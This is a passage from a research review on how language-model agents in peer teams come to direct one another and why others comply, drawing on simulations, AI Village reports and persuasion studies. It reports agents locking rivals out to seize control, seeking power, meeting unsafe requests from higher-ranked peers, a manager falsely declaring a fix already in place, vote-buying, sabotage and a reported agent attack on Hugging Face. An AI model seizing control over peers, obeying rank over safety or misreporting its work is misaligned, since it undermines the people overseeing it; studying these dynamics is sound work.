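These agents probably did not take charge unasked, because the simulation invites every agent to make proposals and the prompts instruct each one to plan which other agents to target and how. The measure also builds in part of the link between proposals and authority, since it assigns zero authority to any agent that makes no proposals to others.

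More importantly, a match doesn't show that the proposal had any effect. Agents in this village soon specialise. If one has already settled into producing the first kind of good and a neighbour proposes that it do so, the neighbour gains authority without having changed anything. To tell whether the proposal had an effect, one would need to know what the recipient would have done without it, as with agent_2's first division of the work.

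The result also depends on separate modules that Ji and colleagues added, which make each agent rate the others' actions emotionally, judge their conduct morally and keep a score of its closeness to each of them. Without these modules, average authority fell by 39% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and by 70% with both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The last two should probably count as one result, because the paper's comparison gives both models identical values for authority, specialisation, coordination and proposals between families. Two different models are unlikely to produce such a match independently, so the figures may have been pooled or copied by mistake.

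### Informal reports

More vivid cases come from outside controlled studies, many of them from the AI Village, a long-running project in which models from several companies work together in public. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the agents have a shared goal, memory files and a computer each, and they communicate through a group chat, email and shared documents.

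*Bot on earth?*, a news feature on the project, recounts that Gemini 2.5 Pro appointed itself "team coordinator" in a joint project, then began ordering Claude Opus 4.1 to stop working on a document "to break the cycle of ...". This is clearly an attempt to take charge, but it would be authority drift only if Claude stopped because of the order. The magazine Shaastra reports another self-appointment, by DeepSeek, after an agent called GPT struggled to level up in a video game the agents had built and were testing.

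Such stories can't give a rate, because people write up the striking episodes and not the uneventful ones. The amount of unreported material is very large. AI Digest, the non-profit that runs the Village, reports on its profile page *Gemini 3.1 Pro* that this one agent sent 3,330 messages in 178 days.

According to the project's own timeline, the organisers told the agents on day 279 to elect a leader who would choose the week's goal. AI Digest reports that several Claude and Gemini models at once proposed voting procedures, while GPT-5 drew up an elaborate timetable with an online ballot. The ballot never appeared, and the agents voted in the chat at 11:25, 50 minutes after the 10:35 deadline. Three candidates tied with nine approvals each, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won the runoff by seven votes to one.

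DeepSeek gained the authority to choose the goal through an election, so this was not drift. The organising before the vote was closer to drift. Nobody had told GPT-5 to run the election, and other agents had offered their own plans. Even with several agents trying to organise it, the group spent most of an hour waiting for a form.

A personal account from a smaller team shows how easily a person can make an agent's self-appointment real. Stark Insider (2026) describes a conference held by two people and six AI agents, at which Claude Code "eagerly appointed himself the presentation coordinator". The writer then had it write prompts for the other models and pasted them in by hand. The other models therefore received Claude Code's instructions through a person who had approved them, and if they complied, they may have been obeying that person.

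OpenAI's agents reportedly also ordered each other to "hold" and "go" during the attack on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but a single incident is weak evidence of how often this happens.

### Differences between models

Gemini models appear often in this evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash left its role in the warehouse, Gemini 2.5 Pro named itself coordinator in the AI Village, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an average authority of 0.38 in the simulated village, about twice the 0.19 given for the other two models. These cases may suggest that Gemini models tend to take charge, but they don't establish it.

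The evidence for this is weak because it comes from three different models and covers three different behaviors: working outside a role, announcing a title, and making proposals that match what others do. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model from the same family, also seems to behave differently. AI Digest's profile describes it as the Village's "tireless implementer", which runs the scripts and merges the code. Another language model wrote that profile, and the page carries a warning that it may contain errors, but it is no weaker as evidence than a newspaper anecdote.

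There is better evidence that models differ in influence. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families in naming games, in which a group of agents must agree on a name for something and no name is correct. The stronger model's choice took over, and within a family, the stronger a model was, the more influence it had. The paper's explanation is that every agent tends to repeat the name that is most common in its memory, and that larger models do this more firmly. An agent that sticks firmly to one name makes it more common in the other agents' memories, so the name gradually spreads.

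No agent in such a game tells another what to do, so the winner has influence without authority. That influence could plausibly contribute to authority, since everyone may end up using the plan of an agent that sticks to it while others waver. But no model became dominant in El Kandoussi's groups, even when the agents could see each other's real names, which is some reason for caution about this idea.

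There is no good comparison of how often different models issue directives that peers actually follow. Wang and colleagues also collected 40 runs with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but don't report how many leaders emerged. A count would not have helped much, because at the rate they found with Qwen, 40 runs would produce an average of 0.3 leaders. Finding none would be unsurprising even if DeepSeek agents led several times as often.

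Counting lasting leaders is an expensive way to compare models. Suppose one model produces them in 5% of groundwater runs and another in 10%. An experimenter would need about 430 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With teams of five at about $18 per agent, the runs would cost roughly $39,000 for each model.

Putting different models into the same team and comparing how many of each agent's directives change what a teammate does would take fewer runs, because every run gives information about every model. The experimenter would have to rotate the agents' names and starting order so that the effect of starting early isn't mistaken for an ability to lead. The experiment should also cover several tasks and prompts, since on the evidence so far, the choice of task alone can change the rate of lasting leaders from about one run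 in twenty to almost none.

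## Why an agent starts directing its peers

Self-appointed leaders were rare in Wang and colleagues' count, and all five appeared on the groundwater task. Any explanation has to fit both results. Identical agents may need something to break ties, or the situation may give one agent a reason to organise the others. Training, imitation of human organisations and a disposition to seek control could also contribute. More than one of these explanations could be true at once. The evidence for most is indirect, because hardly any experiment changes the suspected cause in a team where nobody has assigned authority.

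### Breaking ties between identical agents

Suppose five identical agents face five tasks, any agent can do any task, and all of them choose at the same time without communicating. If they choose at random, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely outcomes, and every agent gets a different task in only 5! = 120 of them. The team therefore covers all five tasks 3.8% of the time. There is a (4/5)⁵ chance, about 33%, that no agent picks a given task, so the team misses 1.6 tasks on average. One agent can prevent this by posting an assignment that gives each agent a different task, as long as the others accept it.

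Real copies can do worse than chance because they tend to prefer the same option. In Anthropic's experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop", though they could have typed almost anything. If copies favoured one of the five tasks that strongly, picking it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, they would cover all five in 0.7% of cases and miss 2.4 tasks on average. These figures are only an illustration, since choosing a branch name isn't the same as choosing a task.

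Anthropic's explanation is that agents running the same model differ only in their context and the code around the model, so they act alike when those match too. Communication doesn't always prevent this. In another of the company's experiments, each agent in a swarm that could communicate had to build something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler that can compile itself.

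Identical agents can't easily coordinate by predicting what their copies will do. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses the term "symmetry trap" for this problem: an agent that sees several equally good targets and tries to predict an identical agent's choice remains just as uncertain. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents were told in their prompts that the same model was playing both roles in a cooperative game. They still switched inconsistently between two workable strategies, and when a strategy needed an ordering, they frequently failed to agree on one.

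So there is a real problem for a leader to solve, but a team can also solve it without one, in several ways. If the agents choose one after another and can see the earlier choices, they cover all five tasks without any orders. They can also use randomness. *LoopBench* (2025) places agents in a ring and has each choose one of two colours, trying to differ from its neighbours. If all five agents in a ring start with red and follow the same fixed rule, they all switch to blue, then back to red, and so on forever. But if each agent switches with a probability of only 30%, there is an 83% chance that some switch and others don't, which breaks the tie in one step. *Theory of Scene* has a third solution, in which each agent works out the division of labour at every step from the scene in front of it, without trying to predict the others.

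A label can also determine which of several otherwise equal agents the others turn to. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split data among up to 100 copies of a model and asked them to compute an answer that depended on all of it. The prompts differed only in the agent's number and its share of the data. When twenty DeepSeek-V3.1 agents had to find the largest number in the whole dataset, they sent nearly all their messages to Agent 0. No agent had better information than the others, so they most likely converged on Agent 0 because of its number.

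This is the best evidence that an arbitrary difference can put one agent at the centre of a team, but it is weaker evidence about authority. Some of the prompts suggested considering a coordinator, and one that Liu and colleagues give as an example includes a question about whether the agents can identify a leader. They also define a leader by the messages it receives, so an agent that collects everyone's numbers and announces the maximum may count as a leader without having told anybody what to do.

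Identical agents also have to break a tie when they choose a leader. *AgentsNet* (2025) tests this by having agents exchange messages and then each say whether it is the leader. The team passes only if exactly one says yes. If each of five agents volunteers at random with a probability of 20%, there is a 41% chance that exactly one volunteers. That is about ten times the chance of dividing five tasks correctly at random, so agreeing on a leader first could be an easier way to divide the work. But this works only if agents volunteer at about the right rate. If each agent volunteers 60% of the time, the chance of getting exactly one leader falls to 8%, usually because several volunteer at once.

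Tie-breaking alone can't explain which agents lead or when. Every team in the large count consisted of copies of one model, yet almost none produced a lasting leader. The teams without one presumably managed with announcements, timing and luck, or tolerated some duplication. In the groundwater run, agent_2 led although it wasn't the lowest-numbered agent, and by the time it took charge, the agents had worked separately for an hour and a half and had different histories. Tie-breaking explains agent_2's later order to agent_4 much better, because the two had just submitted the same configuration.

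A good experiment would divide the work for some teams in their prompts and let other teams divide it themselves. If agents give orders mainly to break ties, the teams with assigned work should give far fewer orders. Replacing the agents' numbers with random names in half of the runs would also test whether an agent's label affects whether it leads.

### Scarcity, disputes and idle agents

Research on human teams suggests that leadership depends on what a team lacks. *Leadership as Coordination Control* cites two classic findings, that capable members and clear tasks can substitute for a leader and that a leader adds value only by providing something the team isn't otherwise getting. If agents respond to such gaps, we would expect them to start directing their peers when resources are scarce, information conflicts, or an agent has nothing else to do.

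On the groundwater task, a two-minute wait between submissions limited each agent to 360 in 12 hours, or ten every 20 minutes. Agent_4 was making 9.1 per 20 minutes before agent_2 told it to wait, so any duplicate used up a slot that could have tested something new. This gave the team a good reason to coordinate, but the limit alone doesn't explain why agent_2 started directing agent_4, since other tasks had the same wait.

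Scarcity can also make matters worse without leading agents to organise. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. The agents had little means of directing each other, so the experiment doesn't test whether scarcity leads to authority, but it shows that agents don't reliably hold back when a resource runs short.

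The groundwater task may be unusual because orders are so easy to write. A step in the search is just two numbers, so agent_2 could assign one by typing "(336.3, 2889.5)" next to a teammate's name, and the teammate could carry it out and report a score within minutes. Assigning part of a formal proof or a program for a graphics chip takes much more explanation, and the agent giving the order may need to do half the work before it can say what it wants. This would explain why all five leaders appeared on this task, but nobody has tested it.

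Disputes are another plausible trigger, since agent_2 settled one. Destefanis and Aste planted disagreements in some of their coding teams. Two agents received versions of a validation rule that differed only on whether an order with a quantity of zero is valid. The hidden tests enforced one version, and neither agent knew which. The message networks had no leader in either of the study's two tasks.

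They also found a dispute they hadn't planted. In one task, eight agents each owned one step of an invoice calculation, and the team had to decide whether to round at each step or only at the end. All ten teams failed because of this question. The agents discussed rounding in every run but never agreed. The convention fell on the boundary between two agents' steps, so neither owned it. A ruling from any agent would have given the team a consistent answer, though possibly a wrong one. This is strong evidence against the idea that an agent will step in whenever a team needs a decision.

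Posting first may help an agent that steps in become the leader. Agent_2's first organising post was roughly the 22nd of the run's 494, so there can't have been many competing plans. It appeared eight minutes after agent_4's breakthrough, while replies on that task typically came 13 minutes after the earlier post. Agent_2 may have become the leader partly because it happened to check the forum at the right moment. To test this, an experimenter could delay a randomly chosen agent's posts by twenty minutes after each breakthrough and see whether the group follows the first plan no matter who writes it.

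A lack of work also doesn't clearly explain why an agent starts directing others. In Destefanis and Aste's eight-agent teams, the four idle agents each sent 13.7 messages per run, compared with 8.4 for the others, but they had to ask for information, so the extra messages aren't evidence of command. Agent_2 kept running its own tests while it directed the others.

These idle agents lacked both work and information, so we can't infer from the result what an idle agent would do if it knew enough to give useful orders. To test this, an experimenter could give the full specification to an agent with no part to write. If idleness leads to directing, this agent should give more orders than a teammate with the same information and a full workload.

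An ordinary line in the prompt can also affect how agents behave. Abrahamsson and colleagues found that coordination through a shared store depended on the model and on a generic workflow instruction that did not appear to invite collaboration. Without that instruction, three quarters of the agents on GPT-6 Astra never saved their own half of the problem after finding the store empty. Agents on GPT-5.4 mini still saved theirs but checked the store again less often. No agent gave orders in this experiment, but it shows that seemingly spontaneous behaviour can depend on a routine instruction.

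The forum teams' prompt included a routine instruction of this kind: "A post a teammate can act on beats a claim of progress." An agent could easily satisfy this by writing a step for a teammate to run. Every team received the advice, so it can't explain why the leaders were all on one task, but removing it might reduce the number of directives on all teams.

### Training

Language-model agents rarely direct others, possibly because of how they are trained. Liu (2026) argues in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* that current models are trained to work alone and that their training data lacks examples of delegation.

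The experiment behind this argument used appointed managers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed GPT-5 mini on 200 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The manager could only read and write text. It asked the worker to investigate, wrote a plan from the worker's reports, and reviewed the result. The pair fixed 124 of the bugs, while Sonnet fixed 120 alone and GPT-5 mini fixed 101 alone. When Sonnet reviewed the worker's result but did not plan the work, the pair fixed 106 of 199.

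The failures are more relevant to the claim about training. In early versions, the manager could open the files itself, which made the results worse. It tended to declare that the fix was already in place instead of analysing the problem. In one run, a manager produced 317 investigation tasks for a single bug and crashed the system. Liu concludes that the arrangement worked because it let each model do something close to what it had learned. The manager wrote text, the worker used tools, and ordinary code moved the pair from one phase to the next.

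These are believable signs of poor delegation, but the experiment compares arrangements of existing models, so the link to training is an inference. A manager could also fail because it misunderstood the bug. In one of the supporting results, GPT-5 mini managed another copy of itself and the pair fixed 21 of 50 bugs, compared with 22 for one copy alone, which is too small a difference to show that the manager made things worse.

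Some models are also no longer trained alone. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, note that the developers of Kimi K2.5 trained its orchestrator while keeping the agents under it fixed. Zarov and colleagues instead train every member of an organisation at once. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same model. They share files and a message board, and work to a deadline.

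The training method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in its more successful attempts. Here, the whole organisation receives one reward. If an attempt scores well compared with others at the same task, training reinforces everything every agent did in it, including the chief executive's hiring decisions, without estimating which agent deserved the credit.

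A middle layer of leads appeared during training. In 15 environments where the organisations had to build software, lead engineers made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 training steps and 11% by the final step, 200. On a separate set of tasks, the share of job titles containing "lead" rose from about 2% to 8.2%. The lead was the most-contacted agent in 78% of software teams, and other specialists read its working log 15 times as often as another peer's.

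Zarov and colleagues suggest that one reason is the time communication takes. Suppose that keeping in touch with one colleague takes a fraction c of an agent's time. If all n agents talk to each other, each spends c(n − 1) of its time coordinating. A hierarchy has only n − 1 links, each of which takes up two agents' time, so the average is 2c(n − 1)/n, which never exceeds 2c. Organisations with two agents spent 12% of their working time on coordination. With c at that value, nine agents would spend 96% of their time coordinating if they all talked to each other, and 21% in a hierarchy. The measured figure for nine agents was 30%, much closer to the hierarchy.

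This is good evidence that a shared reward can lead a model to build hierarchies, but it isn't evidence of authority drift, because the chief executive appointed the leads and the researchers had appointed the chief executive. The leads also did little that looks like directing. They spent 6.5% of their tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists, and made twice as many calls that produced work. In one progress report on a chess engine, the lead listed the remaining failures, named the teammate already working on each, and offered to help. The other agents seem to have gathered around the lead because it was building what they all needed to extend.

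The share of runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to almost 60% during training, though nobody had assigned this behaviour. So a shared reward can make peers more helpful to each other. Zarov and colleagues don't report whether specialists also began giving each other orders.

To isolate the effect of training, one could train one copy of a base model on solo work and another in flat teams with a shared reward, then test both in flat teams on tasks that neither had seen. If learning to delegate is the cause, the second model should give more directives that its peers carry out, even though the task, the prompt and the number of agents are the same. An easier first step would be to compare early and late versions of Avalon-M1, both run without a chief executive.

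### Imitation of human organisations

Language models learn from text, much of which describes managers, project plans and people asking each other for updates. An agent placed in a team may give instructions simply because someone in such a text would do so next.

An agent may direct its peers because it is imitating how people talk in project meetings. The best evidence for this comes from El Kandoussi's group chats, where one agent gave another a deadline for work on a fictional app. Imitation makes the most sense here because, with no real app to build, the order couldn't break a tie over real work or save a scarce resource.

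Agents don't copy everything about human organisations, though. People usually keep a job for a while, but in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, groups of eight agents used 5,006 different role names over the experiments, and in groups of 64, more than half of the names appeared only once. The paper also emphasises how flat these groups were, with at most two layers of management among 64 agents. This is weaker evidence of a difference from human organisations, because a company of 64 people might not have more layers either.

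A more serious problem is that almost any result can look like imitation. Zarov and colleagues compare the leads in Avalon-M1 to the chief surgeon in a "surgical team", an old proposal for organising programmers in which one person builds and the rest assist. The models could have learned this arrangement from human writing, but imitation would also have fitted leads who acted like managers and summarised their subordinates' work. The explanation is only useful if it predicts which kind of organisation the agents will copy.

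Researchers could test whether agents give orders because they imitate human workplaces or because of the situation they are in by changing only the vocabulary. They could tell one set of teams that they are colleagues at a company and another that they are parallel processes sharing a log, with the same task, tools and scoring. If imitation matters, the first set should give more orders, and in the style of an office. The wording should make little difference if the situation matters instead. There is some reason to expect an effect, since rewording the game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* changed some models' strategies, and translating its labels into German changed them further.

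### A disposition to seek control

An agent might also direct its peers because it tends to seek control, whether or not this helps the team. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities, classifies an action as power-seeking if it mainly aims at more control, influence or surplus resources than an agent needs to survive in the short term. Attacking another agent counts as power-seeking if the attacker already has plenty, but as self-preservation if it is trying to avoid starvation.

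In a team with a shared goal, the equivalent would be taking more control than the task requires. An agent with this disposition would likely give orders even when its peers are working well without them, hold on to its position when a better-informed teammate could take over, and accept a lower team score to stay in charge. The last behaviour would be the strongest evidence for this explanation, because none of the others predicts it.

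A desire for control for its own sake does not explain agent_2's behaviour well. Agent_2 did reserve the main line of the search for itself, but only after a collision with agent_4. It also stopped organising the team hours before the end, which an agent that wanted control would have had no obvious reason to do.

The clearest cases of agents seizing control come from Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions to rewrite a program. Control there was a means to an assigned goal, since each agent had to stop the others to follow its instructions. Without the conflict, the agents might not have sought control. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In some runs with the Mythos models, an agent locked the others out and the lockout was later reversed, which suggests that control wasn't the agent's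 ultimate goal.

Zarov and colleagues come closer to testing a team with a shared goal. In one of their safety scenarios, an Avalon-M1 organisation had a chance to take control from humans, and no agent did so at any stage of training. But an agent that leaves humans in charge could still try to dominate its peers, and these organisations already had a chief executive.

There doesn't seem to be a study that tests whether agents are disposed to seek control among equals with a shared goal. A fairly simple one could offer one agent, halfway through a run, the exclusive right to schedule everybody's submissions. In some runs this would help the team, and in others the agent would know that it slows the team down. If the agent accepted only when it helped, that would suggest that the situation explains its choice. Accepting when it hurts would be evidence of such a disposition, provided that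 the agent understood the harm to the team and that the offer didn't read like an instruction to accept. The disposition would itself need explaining, and training would be the obvious cause to examine first.

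## Why other agents follow, or do not

A self-appointed coordinator has authority only while its peers comply. In the groundwater run, the team could have ignored agent_2's orders. A full explanation must therefore cover both why agent_2 started giving orders and why agent_4, which had made the team's main discovery, stopped submitting when a peer told it to.

An agent could comply because the instruction is sensible, in which case it would follow the same instruction from any sender. It could also comply because the sender has rank, or because most of the others already comply and joining them is easier. Agent_2's order was sensible, since the two agents had just wasted a slot. By then the team had also been working from agent_2's instructions for about three hours. Agent_2 had no rank, though giving orders for that long may have given it similar standing.

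To tell these reasons apart, an experiment has to keep the message fixed and change only who sends it or how many others agree. The closest experiments assign rank or expertise in a prompt, so they test appointed authority. Their results apply to self-appointed coordinators only if agents treat a peer that acts like a boss the same way as one that a prompt calls a boss, and no experiment seems to have tested this.

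### When the prompt gives the sender rank

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) paired agents in 14 unequal relationships, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. Each agent had a short persona to match its role. Human judges saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs.

In the persuasion test, one agent tried to change the other's mind, starting with arguments from an existing collection of dialogues. In the safety test, one agent asked the other for something a model should refuse, which could be as mild as a dirty joke. Each test had two versions, one in which the higher-status agent made the attempt and one in which the lower-status agent did. GPT-5 judged the results and agreed with human annotators in roughly 80% of cases.

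| Model | Persuaded by a subordinate | Persuaded by a superior | Met a subordinate's unsafe request | Met a superior's unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

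Superiors did better in every comparison, but not by much. The largest gap was 6.4 points, so rank changed the outcome in at most about one conversation in 16. Most agents refused unsafe requests from their superiors too. The gap in persuasion was smaller in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one, and for some models it shrank slightly as conversations went on.

A prompt asking GPT-5 agents not to be biased by rank cut the gap between superiors' and subordinates' success at persuasion from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2. But superiors then succeeded only 1.8% of the time and subordinates 1.6%, so the prompt seems to have made the agents almost impossible to persuade, whatever the persuader's rank.

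Swapping the roles changes both agents at once. A principal might do better than a teacher because the other agent respects principals, because an agent playing a teacher gives in more easily, or because the principal's later arguments are better. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini says that the models are copying the dynamics of real human conversations. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

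*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis, reports a simpler experiment in which the agents exchanged no arguments. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano rated the sentiment of film reviews, saw each other's ratings and then revised their own. The prompts called one copy a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". The junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, and the senior did so in 24%. The copies were equally capable, so the labels most likely caused the difference.

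Barkett then paired GPT-4.1 nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The weaker model moved its rating towards its partner's in about three quarters of trials, whatever its status. The stronger model did so in 37% of trials when it had the higher status and in about 75% when the weaker model did. Barkett concludes that capability matters more than status, because higher status didn't make the weaker model move less often. But higher status still roughly halved how often the stronger model moved, and GPT-3.5 Turbo may simply change its ratings easily with any partner.

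A label can work by making the agent that has it more stubborn, which fits the explanation in *Belief in Authority*. On one set of texts in that paper's controlled experiment, two GPT-4o agents labeled "General Public" initially agreed on which of two texts was better 91% of the time. Changing only the second agent's label to "Expert", with the conversation word for word the same, lowered agreement to 65%. Changing it to "Judge" lowered agreement to 54%.

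A self-appointed coordinator could benefit from stubbornness even without rank, because agents that change their minds easily may stop objecting to a plan that another agent keeps defending. But this would work only if the coordinator committed to a plan. When an authoritative GPT-4o agent preferred one of the texts, its partner's agreement with it rose by an average of 29 to 36 points over the next few turns, depending on the kind of authority. Agreement fell by a similar amount when the authoritative agent rated the texts equally.

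### A recommendation that the evidence contradicts

The most extreme result comes from a simulated medical team. Huang and colleagues had five agents handle a patient's case in turn. The first added risk scores, and the second applied clinical guidelines and chose the correct treatment, plan A. The third played a senior clinician who distrusted "paper data" and recommended the wrong treatment, plan B. The fourth checked for allergies, dosing errors and similar problems, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

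In one condition, the prompts for the last two agents described the clinician as highly experienced but noted that authorities may be wrong. In the other, the prompts did not present the clinician as an authority. The team chose plan B in all ten runs with the description and plan A in all ten runs without it.

A difference this large is almost certainly not due to chance, though even ten out of ten could come from a true rate of around 70%. The warning that authorities can be wrong wasn't enough to protect the team, even though the second agent had already worked out the correct plan.

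The result may not carry over to teams without assigned authority. The description came from the system's designer, so an agent could reasonably take it as advice about whom to trust. If an agent claimed long experience in a forum post, no designer would have vouched for the claim. The fourth agent also had little freedom to object, because its job was to check procedure, not to choose between treatments.

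### When most of the others already agree

Huang and colleagues also tested whether agents follow a majority. In one experiment, seven agents searched prominent outlets, where a false news story had attracted much attention. Three others checked specialist sources that contradicted it. Another agent summarised the evidence and decided whether the story was true. After five rounds, it wrongly called the story true in six of ten runs.

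Another experiment comes closer to isolating the majority's influence. A moderator had to choose between two fixes for an overheating phone. Analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow the processor, while engineers who had read the diagnostic logs wanted the correct fix, which was to patch a software bug. The moderator's prompt gave it an initial preference.

When seven analysts faced three engineers and the moderator initially preferred the patch, its final decision favored the analysts in all four runs. When seven engineers faced three analysts and the moderator initially sided with the analysts, it switched to the engineers in three of four runs. The moderator abandoned its initial view for the majority's in seven of the eight runs, and the majority was wrong in four of those seven.

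Seven agents also write more than three, so the moderator may have responded to the amount of text arguing for a position rather than the number of supporters. One could test this by using a single fixed argument and varying only how many agents sign it.

A majority of followers can keep a coordinator in charge, but some agents have to comply before there is a majority. Suppose one of four peers complies immediately, and the others comply once one, two and three peers have done so. All four end up complying. If the first peer instead waits for one other to comply, nobody ever does, even though the team's attitudes have barely changed. These numbers are invented, but an effect like this could help explain why agents often give scattered instructions but rarely become lasting leaders. In the groundwater run, agent_2 began by assigning agent_1 mostly tests that agent_1 had already planned, so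 the instructions were easy to follow.

### A manager with the power to punish

In the experiments so far, the superior has a title but no power over anyone. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave one agent real power in a game where every agent tries to maximise its own earnings.

Five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and shares it equally. If c is an agent's contribution and C is the total, the agent ends the round with

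20 − c + 1.6·C/5

An agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each token it contributes, so a selfish agent contributes nothing. But if all five agents contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

A manager sees everyone's contributions and can spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishment, with each token costing the target 3. A worker gains 13.6 tokens by keeping its whole endowment, so a 5-token punishment, which costs the worker 15, makes this unprofitable. The manager can punish two workers this heavily each round. It also has a separate budget for rewards.

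Seyedin and colleagues tested whether the manager or the workers matter more by putting a manager running on one model in charge of four workers running on another. They tried six pairings of models and ran two 20-round trials of each.

| Manager | Workers | Share of decisions to contribute anything | Average contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Grok | 100% | 20.0 |
| Grok | Claude | 100% | 19.9 |
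| Qwen | Claude | 100% | 10.0 |
| Grok | Qwen | 95.0% | 19.0 |
| Claude | Qwen | 92.5% | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o | Qwen | 91.2% | 13.4 |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that the model a worker runs on determines whether it cooperates. Claude and Grok workers always contributed something, and Claude workers did so even under a Qwen manager. Qwen workers sometimes refused under every manager they had.

But this depends on counting any contribution above zero as cooperation, so that an agent giving one token counts the same as one giving 20. The manager seems to matter a great deal when cooperation is measured by the amount contributed, since Claude workers gave twice as much under Grok as under Qwen. In another experiment in the same paper, groups in which the manager and all the workers were Qwen cooperated only 56 to 76% of the time, so Qwen workers apparently did better under another model's management.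 There were two trials per pairing and no estimate of the variance, so it seems safest to say that both the manager and the workers matter.

It is also unclear how much of the compliance came from the manager's power. The results show no punishments or rewards in any of the six pairings. The threat may have been enough, but conversation could also explain the compliance. The paper reports that Grok's cooperation rose from 16% without a manager to 100% with one, but the agents with a manager could also send messages. With messages and no manager, cooperation reached 95% in Grok groups and 62% in Qwen groups. For these two models, adding a manager to the messages made little further difference.

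Peers could sometimes replace the manager. Four Claude agents and one Qwen agent cooperated 99.5% of the time without one. Cooperation fell to between 80.5 and 90% in groups with both Grok and Qwen, from which Seyedin and colleagues infer that a group can keep one reluctant member cooperating but not two. But it also fell to 85.5% when Qwen joined four different models, none of them Grok, so which models make up the majority probably matters too.

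When the manager's job in this game came with a salary, agents running five of the six models also privately offered favours for votes, but the parties kept only 18% of the deals that could be traced. A coordinator in a team with a shared goal and no private earnings has nothing comparable to offer. Elected managers nearly always kept their jobs. The manager changed in none of the 27 elections among copies of one model and in four of the 48 among mixed groups. This is weak evidence of deference, because incumbents typically won against opponents who split the vote.

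### When the team knows who the expert is

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that teams often don't do well even when they are told which member is the expert, which suggests that agents don't simply follow whoever a prompt recommends. Four agents with no assigned roles discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In two of the tasks, they ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In another, they ranked four candidates for student president. In one version of each task, a single agent had all the expert information.

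A team has what Pappu and colleagues call strong synergy if it does at least as well as its best member. For the ranking tasks, they add up how many places each item is from its correct position and compare the team's error with the expert's:

relative synergy gap = (team's error − expert's error) / expert's error

If the expert's ranking is off by 20 places in total and the team's by 36, the gap is 80%.

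Naming the expert in the prompt made no clear difference to the gap, even with prompts designed to encourage deference. On the Moon task, the gap was 79% when the team wasn't told who the expert was and 82% when it was. On the yacht task, it was 56% and 59%. On the student election task, it fell from 99% to 74%, but the uncertainty is about as large as the difference. According to psychological research that Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams do match an expert once they know who it is.

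The transcripts suggest that agents treat the expert's view as one opinion among several. In one Moon discussion, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list, explaining that the spacesuits already regulated temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point, then proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon and election tasks, teams that made more of these compromises did worse, as did teams whose experts gave in. These are only correlations, and a team that starts with stronger disagreements might both compromise more and do worse.

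Teams of eight fell further behind their expert than smaller teams did. The same habit also seems to protect teams somewhat, since an agent told to sabotage the ranking did little damage.

Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of different, mostly stronger models 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks. Here the expert changed from question to question, depending on which model answered correctly.

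| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The paper's headline loss, 6.3 to 41.1%, is the gap between teams that didn't know who the expert was and a hypothetical team that always picks a member with the right answer. When teams are told who the expert is, the gap falls to between 4 and 24%, and they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, so they evidently deferred to expertise to some extent. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that teams lose just as much when they know who the expert is.

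### Rank, expertise and the form of the answer

Agents followed the mistaken clinician but not the Moon expert. Deference to rank rather than expertise doesn't explain this difference well. The clinician's description was about experience, and Barkett's senior agent was both an "expert" and a "leader", so neither experiment isolates rank.

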